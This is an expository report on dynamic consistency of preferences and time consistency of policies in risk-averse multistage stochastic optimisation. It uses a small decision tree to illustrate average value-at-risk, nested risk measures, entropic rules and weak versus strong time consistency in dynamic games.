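# Dynamic consistency of preferences and time consistency of policies

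## What are the two kinds of consistency over time?

Dynamic consistency and time consistency both concern a person who decides in several steps and learns new things between them. Her preferences are dynamically consistent if the way she ranks possible outcomes today fits the way she will rank them later. A plan is time consistent if it was best when she adopted it and is still best when she reaches its later steps. The two properties are closely related but distinct, because a person with dynamically consistent preferences may still pick, among several equally good plans, one that she will later want to revise. Many authors nevertheless treat them as the same property.

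Economists studied the subject first. Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2017), in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, trace it to Robert Strotz, who wrote in the mid-1950s about a person planning his consumption over time. Strotz's planner is consistent if he reconsiders his plan later and still follows it. Researchers now also study the question in the mathematics of financial risk and in multistage stochastic optimisation, which is the study of how to make a series of decisions with chance events between them. Authors in optimisation usually minimise a cost, so smaller numbers are better below.

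### Trees and policies

Such a problem is usually drawn as a decision tree. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) describes one that starts from a single root node and has, at the next stage, one node for each possible chance outcome. Each of those nodes branches again, and so on until the last stage. A path from the root to the last stage is a scenario. Each node represents the history of chance events up to that point, so a decision maker who reaches it knows which events have occurred but not which branch comes next.

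A policy, or plan, fixes a decision for every stage and every history that may arise. Gérard and colleagues quote Richard Bellman, the mathematician who founded dynamic programming: "Do thus-and-thus if you find yourself in this portion of state space". Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, show why a simple list of decisions, one per date, is not enough. Their decision maker manages a stock. Each period has a cost that depends on the stock and her decision, and there is a final cost that depends on the stock left at the end. Nothing in her model is random, so she solves the problem once and writes down a list.

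If the stock then moves exactly as the model predicts, the rest of the list stays optimal, but if a disturbance pushes it off that path, she will generally get different decisions when she solves the problem again a period later. A rule that makes each decision depend on the current stock avoids this problem, because it is optimal from whatever level the stock has reached. The list failed because it left out information, not because of her preferences. Defining a policy as a rule that specifies a decision for every history removes this uninteresting source of inconsistency from the start.

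The examples below all use one small decision tree. From the root, chance leads to node A or node B with equal probability, and each node leads to two equally likely final states. At A, the decision maker chooses between Safe, which costs 9 in both final states, and Gamble, which costs 10 in one and 0 in the other. At B, she has no choice to make and pays a cost k in both final states, where k is 0 or 12 depending on the example. There are no other costs. The only two policies are therefore Safe and Gamble, named after the choice at A.

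| Policy | First state after A | Second state after A | First state after B | Second state after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 9 | k | k |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | k | k |
| Probability seen from the root | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

### Ranking costs today and later

To choose between the rows of this table, the decision maker needs a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The most familiar rule is expected cost, the probability-weighted average over the final states. When k = 0, the expected cost at the root is (9 + 9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4.5 for Safe and (10 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.5 for Gamble, so she plans to gamble.

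Now suppose that chance takes her to A. The states after B are out of reach, and the two remaining states each have a probability of 1/2. Safe costs 9 and Gamble costs 5 on average. The numbers have changed since she made her plan, but she still gambles as planned. If chance takes her to B instead, she has nothing to reconsider.

| Expected cost | From the root, k = 0 | From the root, k = 12 | At A |
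|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Gamble | 2.5 | 8.5 | 5 |

The value of k does not affect the choice between the policies. The expected cost from the root is half the expected cost at A plus half of k. Since k is the same for both policies, the gap between them at the root (2) is half the gap at A (4) and has the same sign.

Her conditional preference at a node is her ranking given what she knows there. A preference system is the whole family of these rankings. It has one rule for each stage, which takes the costs from that stage onwards and returns a value at every node of the stage. Shapiro and Pichler let this value depend on the chance events so far, but not on her earlier decisions. Their standard case, which they call risk neutral, is the one just worked through, with expected cost at the root and conditional expected cost at each later node. Another of their examples uses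 the worst case. At the root she considers the largest cost that can occur, and at a later node the largest that can still occur.

The reference problem is the optimisation problem at the root. A conditional problem is the part of that problem that remains at a later node, with the rule for that node as its objective. In the tree, the conditional problem at A is the choice between a sure 9 and an even chance of 10 or 0.

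### What "optimal later" means

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) contains the classical statement that an optimal plan remains optimal as it is carried out. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that, whatever the initial state and first decisions, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results from those first decisions.

Bellman wanted the principle for computation. The classical method was to list every feasible policy, work out the result of each and pick the best, but he pointed out that the list becomes unmanageable with even a moderate number of stages and choices. With the principle, one can solve for a single decision at a time. In his equation for problems with chance, stated in terms of costs, the lowest expected cost with N stages to go is the minimum, over the decisions available now, of the expected value of the lowest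 cost with N − 1 stages to go. On the tree with k = 0, the lowest expected cost is 5 at A, the smaller of 9 and 5, and 0 at B. The value at the root is therefore (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, which is the value of Gamble, and we can find it without comparing whole policies.

Shapiro and Pichler quote the 1957 version of the principle and call it "quite vague", because it does not specify what optimality at the later stages means. That complaint is fair to the sentence but less fair to Bellman's paper, which defined an optimal policy as the one "most advantageous according to some preassigned criterion". When chance was involved, Bellman's criterion was an average value of the final result. The same kind of average still applies with one stage fewer to go, so his readers had no reason to ask what "optimal" meant later on. Sniedovich (1986) made a related point thirty years before Shapiro and Pichler. In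 *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, he argued that writers had misconstrued the principle because they overlooked the special features of the model for which Bellman had stated it.

The vagueness becomes a problem when someone keeps the principle but replaces the average with another criterion. Suppose the decision maker uses expected cost at the root but looks only at the worst case once she is at A. With k = 0 she still plans to gamble, since 2.5 is less than 4.5. At A the worst case is 10 under Gamble and 9 under Safe, so she switches to Safe. Gamble is still optimal at A by expected cost but not by the worst case, and it is unclear from Bellman's wording which criterion applies.

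Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, proposes that the optimality of a policy at any state of the system should not depend on states that can no longer happen. In the tree, this means that the decision at A must not depend on k. This requirement is sensible and would rule out some criteria, but it leaves more than one. Neither the expected cost at A nor the worst case at A depends on k, yet they lead to different decisions.

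So the later criterion has to be part of the problem from the start. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2019), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, repeat the complaint about Bellman's principle, then fix a preference system and define a policy as time consistent only with respect to that system. Without such a system, whether a plan stays optimal has no definite answer.

### One plan, or every comparison

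Once there is a preference system, one can ask two different things about it.

A preference system is dynamically consistent if, roughly, whenever she would find one cost pattern at least as good as another at every later node, she also finds it at least as good today. This requirement applies to every pair of patterns, including patterns that no policy in the tree can produce. The tree offers only two cost patterns for each value of k, but a preference system also ranks, for example, a cost of 3 in all four states against a cost of 5 in one state and 2 in the others.

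The other kind is time consistency, which applies to a policy in a single problem. A policy that is optimal today is time consistent if the rest of it is still optimal at each later node. Only the chosen policy has to pass this test, and it is compared only with the other policies available in that problem.

The decision maker who is cautious at A shows that the two questions can have different answers. When Safe costs 9, her rankings conflict because she prefers Safe at A and the two policies cost the same at B, yet she prefers Gamble today. Suppose Safe costs 11 instead and her rules stay the same. With k = 0, Gamble is best today (2.5 against 5.5) and also at A, where its worst case of 10 beats a sure 11. She would now keep to her plan, even though the same rules gave conflicting rankings when Safe cost 9. A plan that is consistent in one problem is therefore weak evidence that the preferences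 behind it are consistent.

Expected cost passes the wider test for the same reason that k was irrelevant. The expected cost today is the average of the expected costs at A and at B, whatever the numbers in the four final states, so a pattern that is no worse at either node cannot be worse today.

Time consistency of policies matters to a firm that is about to carry out one production plan, because the firm needs the plan to remain optimal when it reconsiders later. Someone choosing a rule for measuring risk in problems not yet specified needs dynamic consistency of preferences, so that the rule's comparisons between options stay consistent over time.

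### Two names, used both ways

The literature uses the two names inconsistently. De Lara and Leclère (2016), in *Building up time-consistency for risk measures and dynamic optimization*, observe that researchers in optimal control and risk measurement use the same word for different notions. In optimal control it means consistency between the solutions of successive optimisation problems, while in risk measurement it means consistency between successive evaluations of the same uncertain costs. De Lara and Leclère also note that both notions lead to dynamic programming, or nested, equations, which may help explain why the names became confused.

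Carpentier and colleagues use "dynamic consistency" in their title, but they define it as a property of plans, requiring that the strategies that are optimal for the original problem remain optimal for all later ones. In a footnote, they say that they use "dynamically consistent" and "time consistent" to mean the same thing. Decision theorists also often apply "dynamic consistency" to plans. For Hanany and Klibanoff, it requires that updated preferences respect the choices a person made in advance for each contingency. Galanis (2021) likewise writes that it ensures that a plan that is optimal beforehand remains optimal in every period.

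Gérard and colleagues instead use "time consistency" for rankings. They split a process into a head, the part before some date, and a tail, the part from that date on. In their weakest version, if two tails receive the same assessment, then adding the same head to both must again give equal assessments. This definition involves no plan or optimisation. When they describe the wider literature, they link "dynamic consistency" with control problems and "time consistency" with risk measures, which is the reverse of the usage adopted here. They also list older terms, including "coherent dynamic choice" from Hammond and "temporal consistency" from Kreps and Porteus.

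From here on, this report follows the usage of Shapiro and Pichler, which Pichler and colleagues share. It uses "dynamic consistency" only for preference systems and "time consistency" only for optimal policies, even where a source uses the other term. In an unfamiliar paper, the definition is a safer guide than the name. A definition that compares the rankings of two arbitrary cost patterns at two dates is about dynamic consistency, while one that starts from an optimal policy and looks at what remains of it later is about time consistency.

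## When is a preference system dynamically consistent?

An exact definition of dynamic consistency has to specify which costs each rule takes into account. Pichler and colleagues compare streams of costs. A stream lists one cost for each stage, and the costs at later stages may depend on chance. Take an earlier stage s, a later stage t, and two streams Z and Z′ that have identical costs from s up to the stage just before t. Write Rₜ for the rule of stage t. The system is dynamically consistent if, for all such stages and streams,

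Rₜ(Zₜ, Zₜ₊₁, …) ≤ Rₜ(Z′ₜ, Z′ₜ₊₁, …) at every node of stage t

implies

Rₛ(Zₛ, Zₛ₊₁, …) ≤ Rₛ(Z′ₛ, Z′ₛ₊₁, …) at every node of stage s.

The implication runs only from later preferences to earlier ones. Someone who prefers Z today may still find it worse at one of the later nodes, provided it is better at another.

The definition compares streams, so it also covers rules that depend on how costs are spread over time. One of Pichler and colleagues' examples values a stream by the largest cost that can occur at any single stage. A household that must pay each month's bills from that month's income might reason this way, and it could prefer one stream to another with the same total.

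Most work on risk-averse optimisation considers only total cost, which shortens the definition. Let ρₜ(Z) be the value that the stage-t rule gives to a total cost Z. The system is dynamically consistent if ρₜ(Z) ≤ ρₜ(Z′) at every node of stage t implies ρₛ(Z) ≤ ρₛ(Z′) at every node of any earlier stage s. The condition about identical earlier costs is unnecessary here because Z and Z′ include all costs.

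The stream version implies the total-cost version, since one can place each total in the last stage and set all earlier costs to zero. The reverse holds if the rules are translation equivariant, which means that adding a cost she already knows raises the value by exactly that cost. Suppose the two streams share earlier costs that add up to C. She knows C by stage t, so

ρₜ(C + remaining costs) = C + ρₜ(remaining costs).

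C raises both values by the same amount, so she ranks the totals at stage t as she ranks the remaining costs. By the total-cost version, that ranking also holds at stage s.

A rule without this property can pass one version and fail the other. Suppose the decision maker values a cost by its expected square, has already paid 10 at the root, and faces the tree with Safe costing only 6. If she counts only costs from A onwards, she gets 36 for Safe and (100 + 0)/2 = 50 for Gamble, so she prefers Safe. If she includes the 10, the total is 16 under Safe, with a square of 256, and 20 or 10 under Gamble, with an average square of 250. She therefore prefers Gamble from the root, where the whole stream counts, so the stream version fails. The total-cost version holds because the expected square at the root is the average of the expected squares at A and at B.

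### Working back from later values

It would be tedious to check every pair of cost streams. A more practical test is whether the system is recursive, meaning that she can compute today's value of a stream from its values at a later stage. For total costs the condition is

ρₛ(Z) = ρₛ(ρₜ(Z)).

She computes the right-hand side by finding the value of Z at each node of stage t, treating these values as costs, and applying the rule of stage s to them. Expected cost passes this test, which is why, with k = 0, the values at A and B were enough to find Gamble's 2.5 at the root. The worst case also passes, because the largest possible cost is the largest of the worst cases at the separate nodes.

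A recursive system is dynamically consistent if its rules are also monotone, so that higher costs never lower the assessed value. The proof takes one line. If ρₜ(Z) ≤ ρₜ(Z′) at every node of stage t, then

ρₛ(Z) = ρₛ(ρₜ(Z)) ≤ ρₛ(ρₜ(Z′)) = ρₛ(Z′).

The equalities follow from recursiveness and the inequality from monotonicity. Pichler and colleagues prove the stream version in the same way. In that version, the inputs to the stage-s rule are the earlier costs and the later value Rₜ. The earlier costs are identical, so the inputs for the two streams differ only in Rₜ.

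The converse needs more assumptions. Shapiro and Pichler show that a dynamically consistent system is recursive if its rules are translation equivariant and give a value of zero to a cost of zero. For the proof, let Y = ρₜ(Z), which she knows at stage t. Then

ρₜ(Y) = ρₜ(0 + Y) = ρₜ(0) + Y = Y = ρₜ(Z).

Y and Z therefore have the same value at every node of stage t. Dynamic consistency applied in both directions gives them the same value at stage s, so ρₛ(Z) = ρₛ(Y) = ρₛ(ρₜ(Z)).

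The result requires the normalisation that zero cost has zero value. Suppose the decision maker uses expected cost at the root and expected cost plus 1 at A and B. The extra 1 never changes a ranking, so her system is dynamically consistent. But if she works back from the later values, she gets 3.5 for Gamble instead of 2.5. The expected square fails for a similar reason. Gamble has a value of 50 at A and 0 at B, and the expected square of those values is 1,250, but the expected square of its cost from the root is 25. Taking the square root of every value solves the problem without changing any ranking. Gamble is then worth √50 at A and 0 at B, and the square root of (50 + 0)/2 is 5, which is also the square root of 25. Changing the scale of a system's values can therefore affect whether it is recursive, but not whether it is dynamically consistent, because dynamic consistency depends only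 on the rankings.

Shapiro and Pichler credit the converse to Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, who proved it for a class of coherent rules in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman’s principle* (2007). A rule is coherent if it is monotone, translation equivariant, convex (so that the value of a mix of two cost patterns is never worse than the average of their values) and positively homogeneous (so that doubling all costs doubles the value). A coherent rule gives zero cost a value of zero, so their theorem does not list the normalisation as a separate condition.

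### A reversal under average value-at-risk

A preference system can be coherent at each stage and still be dynamically inconsistent. The standard example uses average value-at-risk (AV@R), also known as conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall, which is the mean cost over the worst share 1 − α of cases. At α = 0 it is the expected cost, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst-case cost. An obvious way to turn AV@R into a preference system is to apply it at every node to the costs still possible there.

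On the tree, let α = 1/2 and k = 0. At the root there are four equally likely states, so the worst half is the two with the highest costs. Their costs are 9 and 9 under Safe (mean 9) and 10 and 0 under Gamble (mean 5), so she plans to gamble. At A only two states remain, so the worst half is a single state. It costs 9 under Safe and 10 under Gamble, so she now prefers Safe. At B both policies cost 0. Safe is therefore at least as good at every later node but worse at the root, which violates dynamic consistency.

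The reversal happens because "the worst half" refers to different sets of states at the two dates. From the root, the two states after A make up the worst half, so the rule averages over them. At A, the rule counts only the worse of the two. In this example she is in the same position as the earlier decision maker who planned by expected cost and switched to the worst case on reaching A.

AV@R also fails a weaker requirement considered by Artzner and colleagues, that a position acceptable at every node tomorrow should be acceptable today. A position is acceptable when its value, measured as a cost, is at most zero. Their counterexample has two nodes with three final states each, all six equally likely. The costs are 10, −12 and −14 after one node and 20, −22 and −22 after the other, where negative numbers are gains. The rule averages the costs over the worst two-thirds of cases. Tomorrow's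 value is (10 − 12)/2 = −1 at one node and (20 − 22)/2 = −1 at the other, so the position is acceptable at both. Today the worst two-thirds are the four states with costs 20, 10, −12 and −14, and their mean is 1. A supervisor using this rule would therefore reject the position today, knowing that she would accept it tomorrow whatever happened.

### Nested average value-at-risk

The usual fix, nested AV@R, builds the preference system backwards from the end. The decision maker first applies AV@R at each node of the second-to-last stage, where one chance step remains. She then treats the results as costs, applies AV@R to them one stage earlier, and continues this way to the root, so each application covers only one chance step.

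On the tree with α = 1/2 and k = 0, the values at A are again 9 for Safe and 10 for Gamble, and both policies have a value of 0 at B. At the root she applies AV@R to two equally likely numbers, which are 9 and 0 for Safe and 10 and 0 for Gamble. The worst half is the larger number, so the value at the root is 9 for Safe and 10 for Gamble, and she prefers Safe at both dates.

| Value with α = 1/2, k = 0 | From the root | At A | At B |
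|---|---|---|---|
| AV@R, Safe | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| AV@R, Gamble | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Nested AV@R, Safe | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Nested AV@R, Gamble | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This agreement holds in general because AV@R is monotone, and Shapiro and Pichler prove that any system built from monotone one-step rules is dynamically consistent. Their proof uses the same argument as for recursive systems.

A remark in the same paper describes nested AV@R as "not dynamically consistent". Read literally, this is wrong. It contradicts the proposition, which is correct, and a later paragraph that uses nested AV@R as an example of a dynamically consistent system. Just before the remark, Shapiro and Pichler note that nested AV@R is not strictly monotone, so they may have meant that it lacks *strict* dynamic consistency, which is true. Or they may have had in mind a mixed system, in which a decision maker uses nested AV@R at the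 root but ordinary AV@R at later stages. Such a system can be inconsistent once two or more chance steps remain. For example, if the whole tree above came after one more chance step, she would prefer Gamble on reaching the tree (5 against 9), but her nested rule at the start would favour Safe. Dynamic consistency is a property of the whole family of rules, so specifying nested AV@R at one date is not enough to determine it.

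If every one-step rule is coherent, the nested rule is also coherent. Shapiro and Pichler interpret the nested value as a sum of insurance premiums, with the decision maker buying cover at each stage for only the next period. This interpretation makes sense for someone who insures or reports period by period, but it is less natural for someone who cares only about the total cost at the end.

### What nesting gives up

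The nested value depends on what she learns at the first step as well as on how likely each total cost is. Suppose the four equally likely states cost 18, 9, 9 and 0, and let α = 1/4, so AV@R averages over the worst three-quarters of cases. For two equally likely numbers, AV@R is then two-thirds of the larger plus one-third of the smaller. If 18 and 9 follow A while 9 and 0 follow B, the values at the nodes are 15 and 6, and the nested value at the root is 12. If 18 and 0 follow A while 9 and 9 follow B, the values at the nodes are 12 and 9, and the nested value is 11. The two arrangements give every total cost the same probability and differ only in what she learns at the first step. Ordinary AV@R is 12 for both.

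Nesting can also make a rule much more severe. When every node has two equally likely branches and α = 1/2, each application of AV@R gives the value of the worse branch, so the nested value is the worst case, however long the tree is. After ten chance steps, the worst path has a probability of 1/1,024, whereas ordinary AV@R averages over the worst 512 of the 1,024 paths. Someone who chose α = 1/2 to be moderately cautious would get an extremely cautious rule. But nesting does not always raise the value. In Artzner and colleagues' example, the value is −1 at both nodes, so the nested value today is −1, while the ordinary value is 1.

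A milder construction, which Shapiro and Pichler take from Pflug and Römisch, applies the risk measure to each stage's cost one step ahead and averages the results over the earlier chance events. With α = 1/2 and k = 0, the value at the root is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 for Safe and (10 + 0)/2 = 5 for Gamble. She prefers Safe at both dates, as under nested AV@R, but the values at the root are about half as large. She can therefore have dynamically consistent preferences without compounding her caution at every stage.

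### Rules that depend only on the distribution

It is natural to ask whether a cleverer rule could be dynamically consistent and still depend only on the probability distribution of total cost. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, show how few such rules there are. They consider systems that are monotone, translation equivariant and normalised, and they add three requirements. The value at the root depends only on the distribution of cost, the system is recursive (their term is "time consistent"), and a cost that occurs with positive probability and is otherwise zero has a positive value. Converted to costs, the only systems that qualify are

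ρₜ(Z) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γZ) | what she knows at stage t],

with the same number γ at every stage. These are the entropic rules. A positive γ gives large costs extra weight, and the weight grows with γ. In the limit γ = 0 the rule is expected cost, and at γ = ∞ it is the worst case. Negative values of γ also qualify, but they describe someone who likes risk, and the rule is then not convex.

The table shows the entropic values of the two policies with k = 0.

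| | Root, γ = 0.1 | At A, γ = 0.1 | Root, γ = 1 | At A, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.48 | 9 | 8.31 | 9 |
| Gamble | 3.57 | 6.20 | 8.61 | 9.31 |

With γ = 0.1 she gambles and with γ = 1 she plays safe, and either way her choices at the root and at A agree. If she used γ = 0.1 at the root and γ = 1 at A, she would plan to gamble but prefer Safe on reaching A, which is why γ is required to be constant.

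Expected cost and the worst case are the only coherent rules that are recursive and depend only on the distribution. The other entropic rules are not coherent because they are not positively homogeneous, so doubling every cost can more than double the value. With γ = 0.1, an even chance of 10 or 0 has a value of 6.20, but an even chance of 20 or 0 has a value of 14.34. Whether that is a defect depends on the application. A firm may reasonably consider a doubled risk more than twice as bad, but it must then rescale γ if it changes currency. Nested AV@R with α strictly between 0 and 1 is coherent and recursive, but in general it is neither expected cost nor the worst case, so by the theorem it must depend on more than the distribution.

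Kupper and Schachermayer's proof shows why a single number is enough. It uses a coin toss that adds or subtracts a tiny amount ε. Since the rule depends only on distributions, it gives a fresh toss the same value at every stage. One can add a small fixed amount to each toss so that the rule values it at zero, and then find the γ for which the entropic rule does too. Recursiveness then implies that a series of these tosses also has a value of zero, even if it stops at a time that depends on earlier results. When ε is small, one can choose the stopping time so that the series approximates any bounded cost as closely as desired, so the value of the tosses determines the value of every bounded cost.

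The proof relies on Kupper and Schachermayer's assumptions that there is no last stage and that each stage brings a new independent draw from a continuous range. A tree with only a few states allows fewer comparisons, so the theorem does not apply directly to it. But the restriction still applies to anyone who wants one rule for problems of every size and length.

Dropping translation equivariance allows more rules. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions, the allowed rules have the form u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]), where u is any continuous increasing function. One example, for positive costs, is the square root of the expected squared cost. These rules are all versions of expected utility, in the sense that each averages a transformed cost and converts the average back into a cost.

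### When it matters how early she learns

Under both nested AV@R and the milder construction, the value of a cost can depend on when the decision maker learns about it. Economists had already studied such preferences for their own sake. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for a person who distinguishes between lotteries according to when their uncertainty resolves. At each date, her ranking of lotteries satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility. A separate axiom connects the dates. It requires that if two options have the same outcome now, she ranks them today exactly as she will rank their continuations tomorrow. This is close to the definition of dynamic consistency for streams, which also holds the earlier costs fixed, but here the implication runs in both directions.

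In terms of costs, these axioms lead to a recursive formula. Today's value is the expectation of a function of the current cost and tomorrow's value, and the function increases with tomorrow's value. If the function is curved, its curvature determines whether she prefers to learn the outcome early or late. Suppose she will pay 10 or 0 with equal probability at the end. At the middle stage she uses expected cost, and at the root she takes the expected square of the middle values. If the first chance step reveals the outcome, the middle values are 10 and 0 and the root value is (100 + 0)/2 = 50. If she learns only at the last step, both middle values are 5 and the root value is 25, so she prefers to learn late. Kreps and Porteus point out that no single utility function over the payoffs themselves can represent such choices. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus,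 1979) extended these preferences to strategies in sequential decision problems.

Economists are still studying the trade-offs of this flexibility. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, consider three properties a modeller might want. The preferences should be consistent over time, allow indifference about when risk resolves, and separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to spreading consumption over time. For general sets of choices, the standard dynamic models cannot have all three.

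### When she is unsure of the probabilities

So far the decision maker has known the probabilities. If she is unsure of them, she can consider a set of probabilities and value each cost by its highest expected value over the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the axioms for one period in 1989, and Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider extended them to several periods in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003). Under Epstein and Schneider's consistency axiom, which resembles the definition above, if two plans agree up to today and one is at least as good as the other in every event tomorrow, it is at least as good today. When the decision maker learns something, she updates every probability in her set by the usual rule for conditional probability.

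The axiom holds only if the set is what Epstein and Schneider call rectangular. On the tree, a probability has two components: the chance of reaching A rather than B, and the chances of the final states once she is at A or B. A set is rectangular if combining the first component of any member with the second component of any other always gives a member of the set. Artzner and colleagues arrived at the same condition in their work on risk measurement and called it stability. They prove that for the worst expected value over a suitable set of probabilities, stability, recursiveness and dynamic consistency are equivalent. Roorda, Schumacher and Engwerda (2005), in *Coherent Acceptability Measures in Multiperiod Models*, also obtained a product property of the probabilities when they added dynamic consistency to the coherence axioms. The two lines of work differ in their assumptions. For example,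 Epstein and Schneider do not require translation equivariance, and Artzner and colleagues allow infinitely many states.

A simple rectangular set for the tree allows any chance between 0.4 and 0.6 at each node, independently of the other nodes. With k = 0, the highest expected cost at A is 9 for Safe and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for Gamble. At the root it is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for Safe and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for Gamble, so she gambles at both dates. Artzner and colleagues use such a set for a longer series of coin tosses, each of which raises or lowers the total cost by 1. If the chance can range from (1 − d)/2 to (1 + d)/2 at every toss, the value of the total cost after N tosses is dN. With d = 0.2, as in the tree, ten tosses have a value of 2, although their expected cost with a fair coin is 0.

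AV@R at α = 1/2 fits into the same framework, but it is dynamically inconsistent because its set of probabilities is not rectangular. On the tree, AV@R at the root is the highest expected cost over all probabilities that give each final state at most 1/2. One member of this set gives 1/2 to each of the two states after A, so she is certain to reach A. Another gives 1/2 to the first state after A and 1/2 to a state after B, so the first state is certain once she is at A. Combining the chance of reaching A from the first member with the chances at A from the second gives the first state a probability of 1, which is more than the set allows. To make the set rectangular, she would have to enlarge it until it contained every probability on the four states. The value would then be the worst case, which is also what nested AV@R gives on this tree. This would restore dynamic consistency, but the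 larger set would include the possibility that Gamble is certain to cost 10, which her original set ruled out.

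## When is a policy time-consistent?

A decision maker can test a policy for time consistency only within a particular problem. Pichler and colleagues start from a policy that is optimal for the reference problem. Write x̄ₜ for the decision that the policy prescribes at stage t, fₜ for the cost of that stage, and n for the last stage. The policy is time consistent if, at every node of each later stage t before the last, its remaining decisions x̄ₜ, …, x̄ₙ minimise

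Rₜ(fₜ(xₜ), …, fₙ(xₙ))

over all feasible decisions, given that she chose x̄ₜ₋₁ one stage earlier. The last condition matters because earlier decisions limit later ones. An investor, for example, can only invest the money that her earlier choices have left her.

### The policy, the feasible set and the later objectives

Whether a policy is time-consistent depends on the policy, the set of feasible decisions, and the rules Rₜ that she will use later. Changing any one of these alone can change the answer.

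In the tree with k = 0, if she applies AV@R with α = 1/2 at every node, she plans to gamble but then prefers Safe at A, so Gamble is optimal at the root but not time consistent. If she instead uses expected cost at A, Gamble's value there is 5 and Safe's is 9, so the same policy is time consistent. Gamble is also optimal at both dates if she keeps AV@R at A but finds there that a sure cost of 10.5 has replaced Safe as the only alternative.

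To see the effect of the policy alone, we set k = 12 and return to the original choices and AV@R at every node. The two states after B are now the worst half whatever she does at A, so both policies have a value of 12 at the root and are optimal there. At A, Safe is better, so Safe is time consistent and Gamble is not, although both solve the same problem.

| Case | Policy tested | Value at the root, against the alternative | Value at A, against the alternative | Time consistent? |
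|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0, AV@R at every node | Gamble | 5 against 9 | 10 against 9 | No |
| Expected cost at A | Gamble | 5 against 9 | 5 against 9 | Yes |
| Sure cost of 10.5 replaces Safe | Gamble | 5 against 10.5 | 10 against 10.5 | Yes |
| k = 12, AV@R at every node | Gamble | 12 against 12 | 10 against 9 | No |
| k = 12, AV@R at every node | Safe | 12 against 12 | 9 against 10 | Yes |

### Chance events and her own past decisions

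The test covers every node that chance can reach, so the policy would have to be optimal at A even if A had a probability of only one in a thousand. But the test does not cover nodes that she could reach only by departing from the policy.

Suppose she uses expected cost, k = 0, and she can pay 3 at the root for a discount that lowers the cost of Safe from 9 to 4. Her best policy is to refuse the discount and gamble at A, for an expected cost of 2.5. If she buys the discount, her lowest possible expected cost is 3 + 4/2 = 5. Her policy is time consistent because, at A without the discount, Gamble costs 5 on average and Safe costs 9. If she had bought the discount by mistake, Safe would be the better choice at A, costing 4 instead of 5. The policy is still time consistent, because she never buys the discount when she follows it.

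Whether this is a gap in the definition depends on how reliably she carries out her decisions. An investor who places an order usually gets what she ordered, but a robot's wheels can slip, and its designer will want a plan that still works after they do. The designer can model the slip as a chance event, which the definition covers, or require a stronger kind of consistency.

### Weak and strong time consistency

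Researchers who study dynamic games call the two requirements weak and strong time consistency. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, bases his definitions on a 1989 paper by the control theorist Tamer Başar. A solution is weakly time consistent if, after all players have followed it up to any point, the rest of it solves the remaining game. It is strongly time consistent if the rest of it solves the remaining game whatever the players did earlier. Strong time consistency therefore implies weak time consistency. Pichler and colleagues' definition corresponds to weak time consistency for a single decision maker, with chance events added.

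The difference matters more in games because one player's plan for situations that never arise can influence what the others do. Başar (2026) illustrates this in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* with a two-round game he first published in 1974. A number x starts at a known value. In the first round both players add something to it, and in the second round only player 1 does. Each player wants the final number near zero and dislikes making large moves. In the simplest case, player 1 tries to minimize the square of the final number plus the squares of his two moves, and player 2 tries to minimize the square of the final number plus the square of her one move.

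Başar looks for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies such that neither player can lower his or her cost by changing strategy alone. There are uncountably many. In one family of them, player 1 uses the second-round rule

u = −x/2 + p(x² − X²),

where x is the number he finds after the first round, X is the number he expected to find, and p is a constant. If everyone follows the plan, x equals X, the second term vanishes, and he adds −x/2, which is his best move. These equilibria are therefore all weakly time consistent. If x differs from X, his best move is still −x/2, but his rule prescribes something else unless p = 0. Başar identifies p = 0 as the strongly time consistent equilibrium.

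The choice of p greatly affects the costs. Let x start at 7. With p = 0, the first moves are −2 and −1, player 1 then adds −2, and the final number is 2. Player 1's cost is 12 and player 2's is 5. With p = 7/8, player 1 opens with −1 and player 2 with −4, player 1 then adds −1, and the final number is 1. The costs are 3 and 17. Player 2 makes the large move because if she added only −1, player 1 would find x = 5, and his rule would have him add 15.875. That would hurt her badly, but it would also give him a second-round cost of about 688, when he could have 12.5 by adding −2.5. She has little reason to believe that he would do it, but the weak test does not cover this case because it lies off the planned path.

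Başar's remedy is to add a small random disturbance that can push x to any value. Player 1 can then no longer plan a bad response at some value of x on the grounds that x will never get there, and only one equilibrium of the original game survives. Similar reasoning applies to a single decision maker. If chance alone can take her to every situation that her own mistakes could create, a test at every chance node covers those situations too, which makes the weak test nearly as demanding as the strong one.

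The remedy does not always produce strong time consistency. In a continuous-time version of the game, Başar lets player 2 see only the starting value, so she must commit to a schedule of moves in advance, which game theorists call an open-loop strategy. The disturbance again leaves a single equilibrium, but it is not strongly time consistent, because her schedule cannot respond to what happens. According to the University of Padua's lecture slides *Time consistency* (2023), every open-loop Nash equilibrium is weakly time consistent. The slides equate strong time consistency with subgame perfection, which means that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. *On the Volatility of Optimal Control Policies* (2020) likewise derives subgame perfection from strong time consistency and warns that weak time consistency is not enough.

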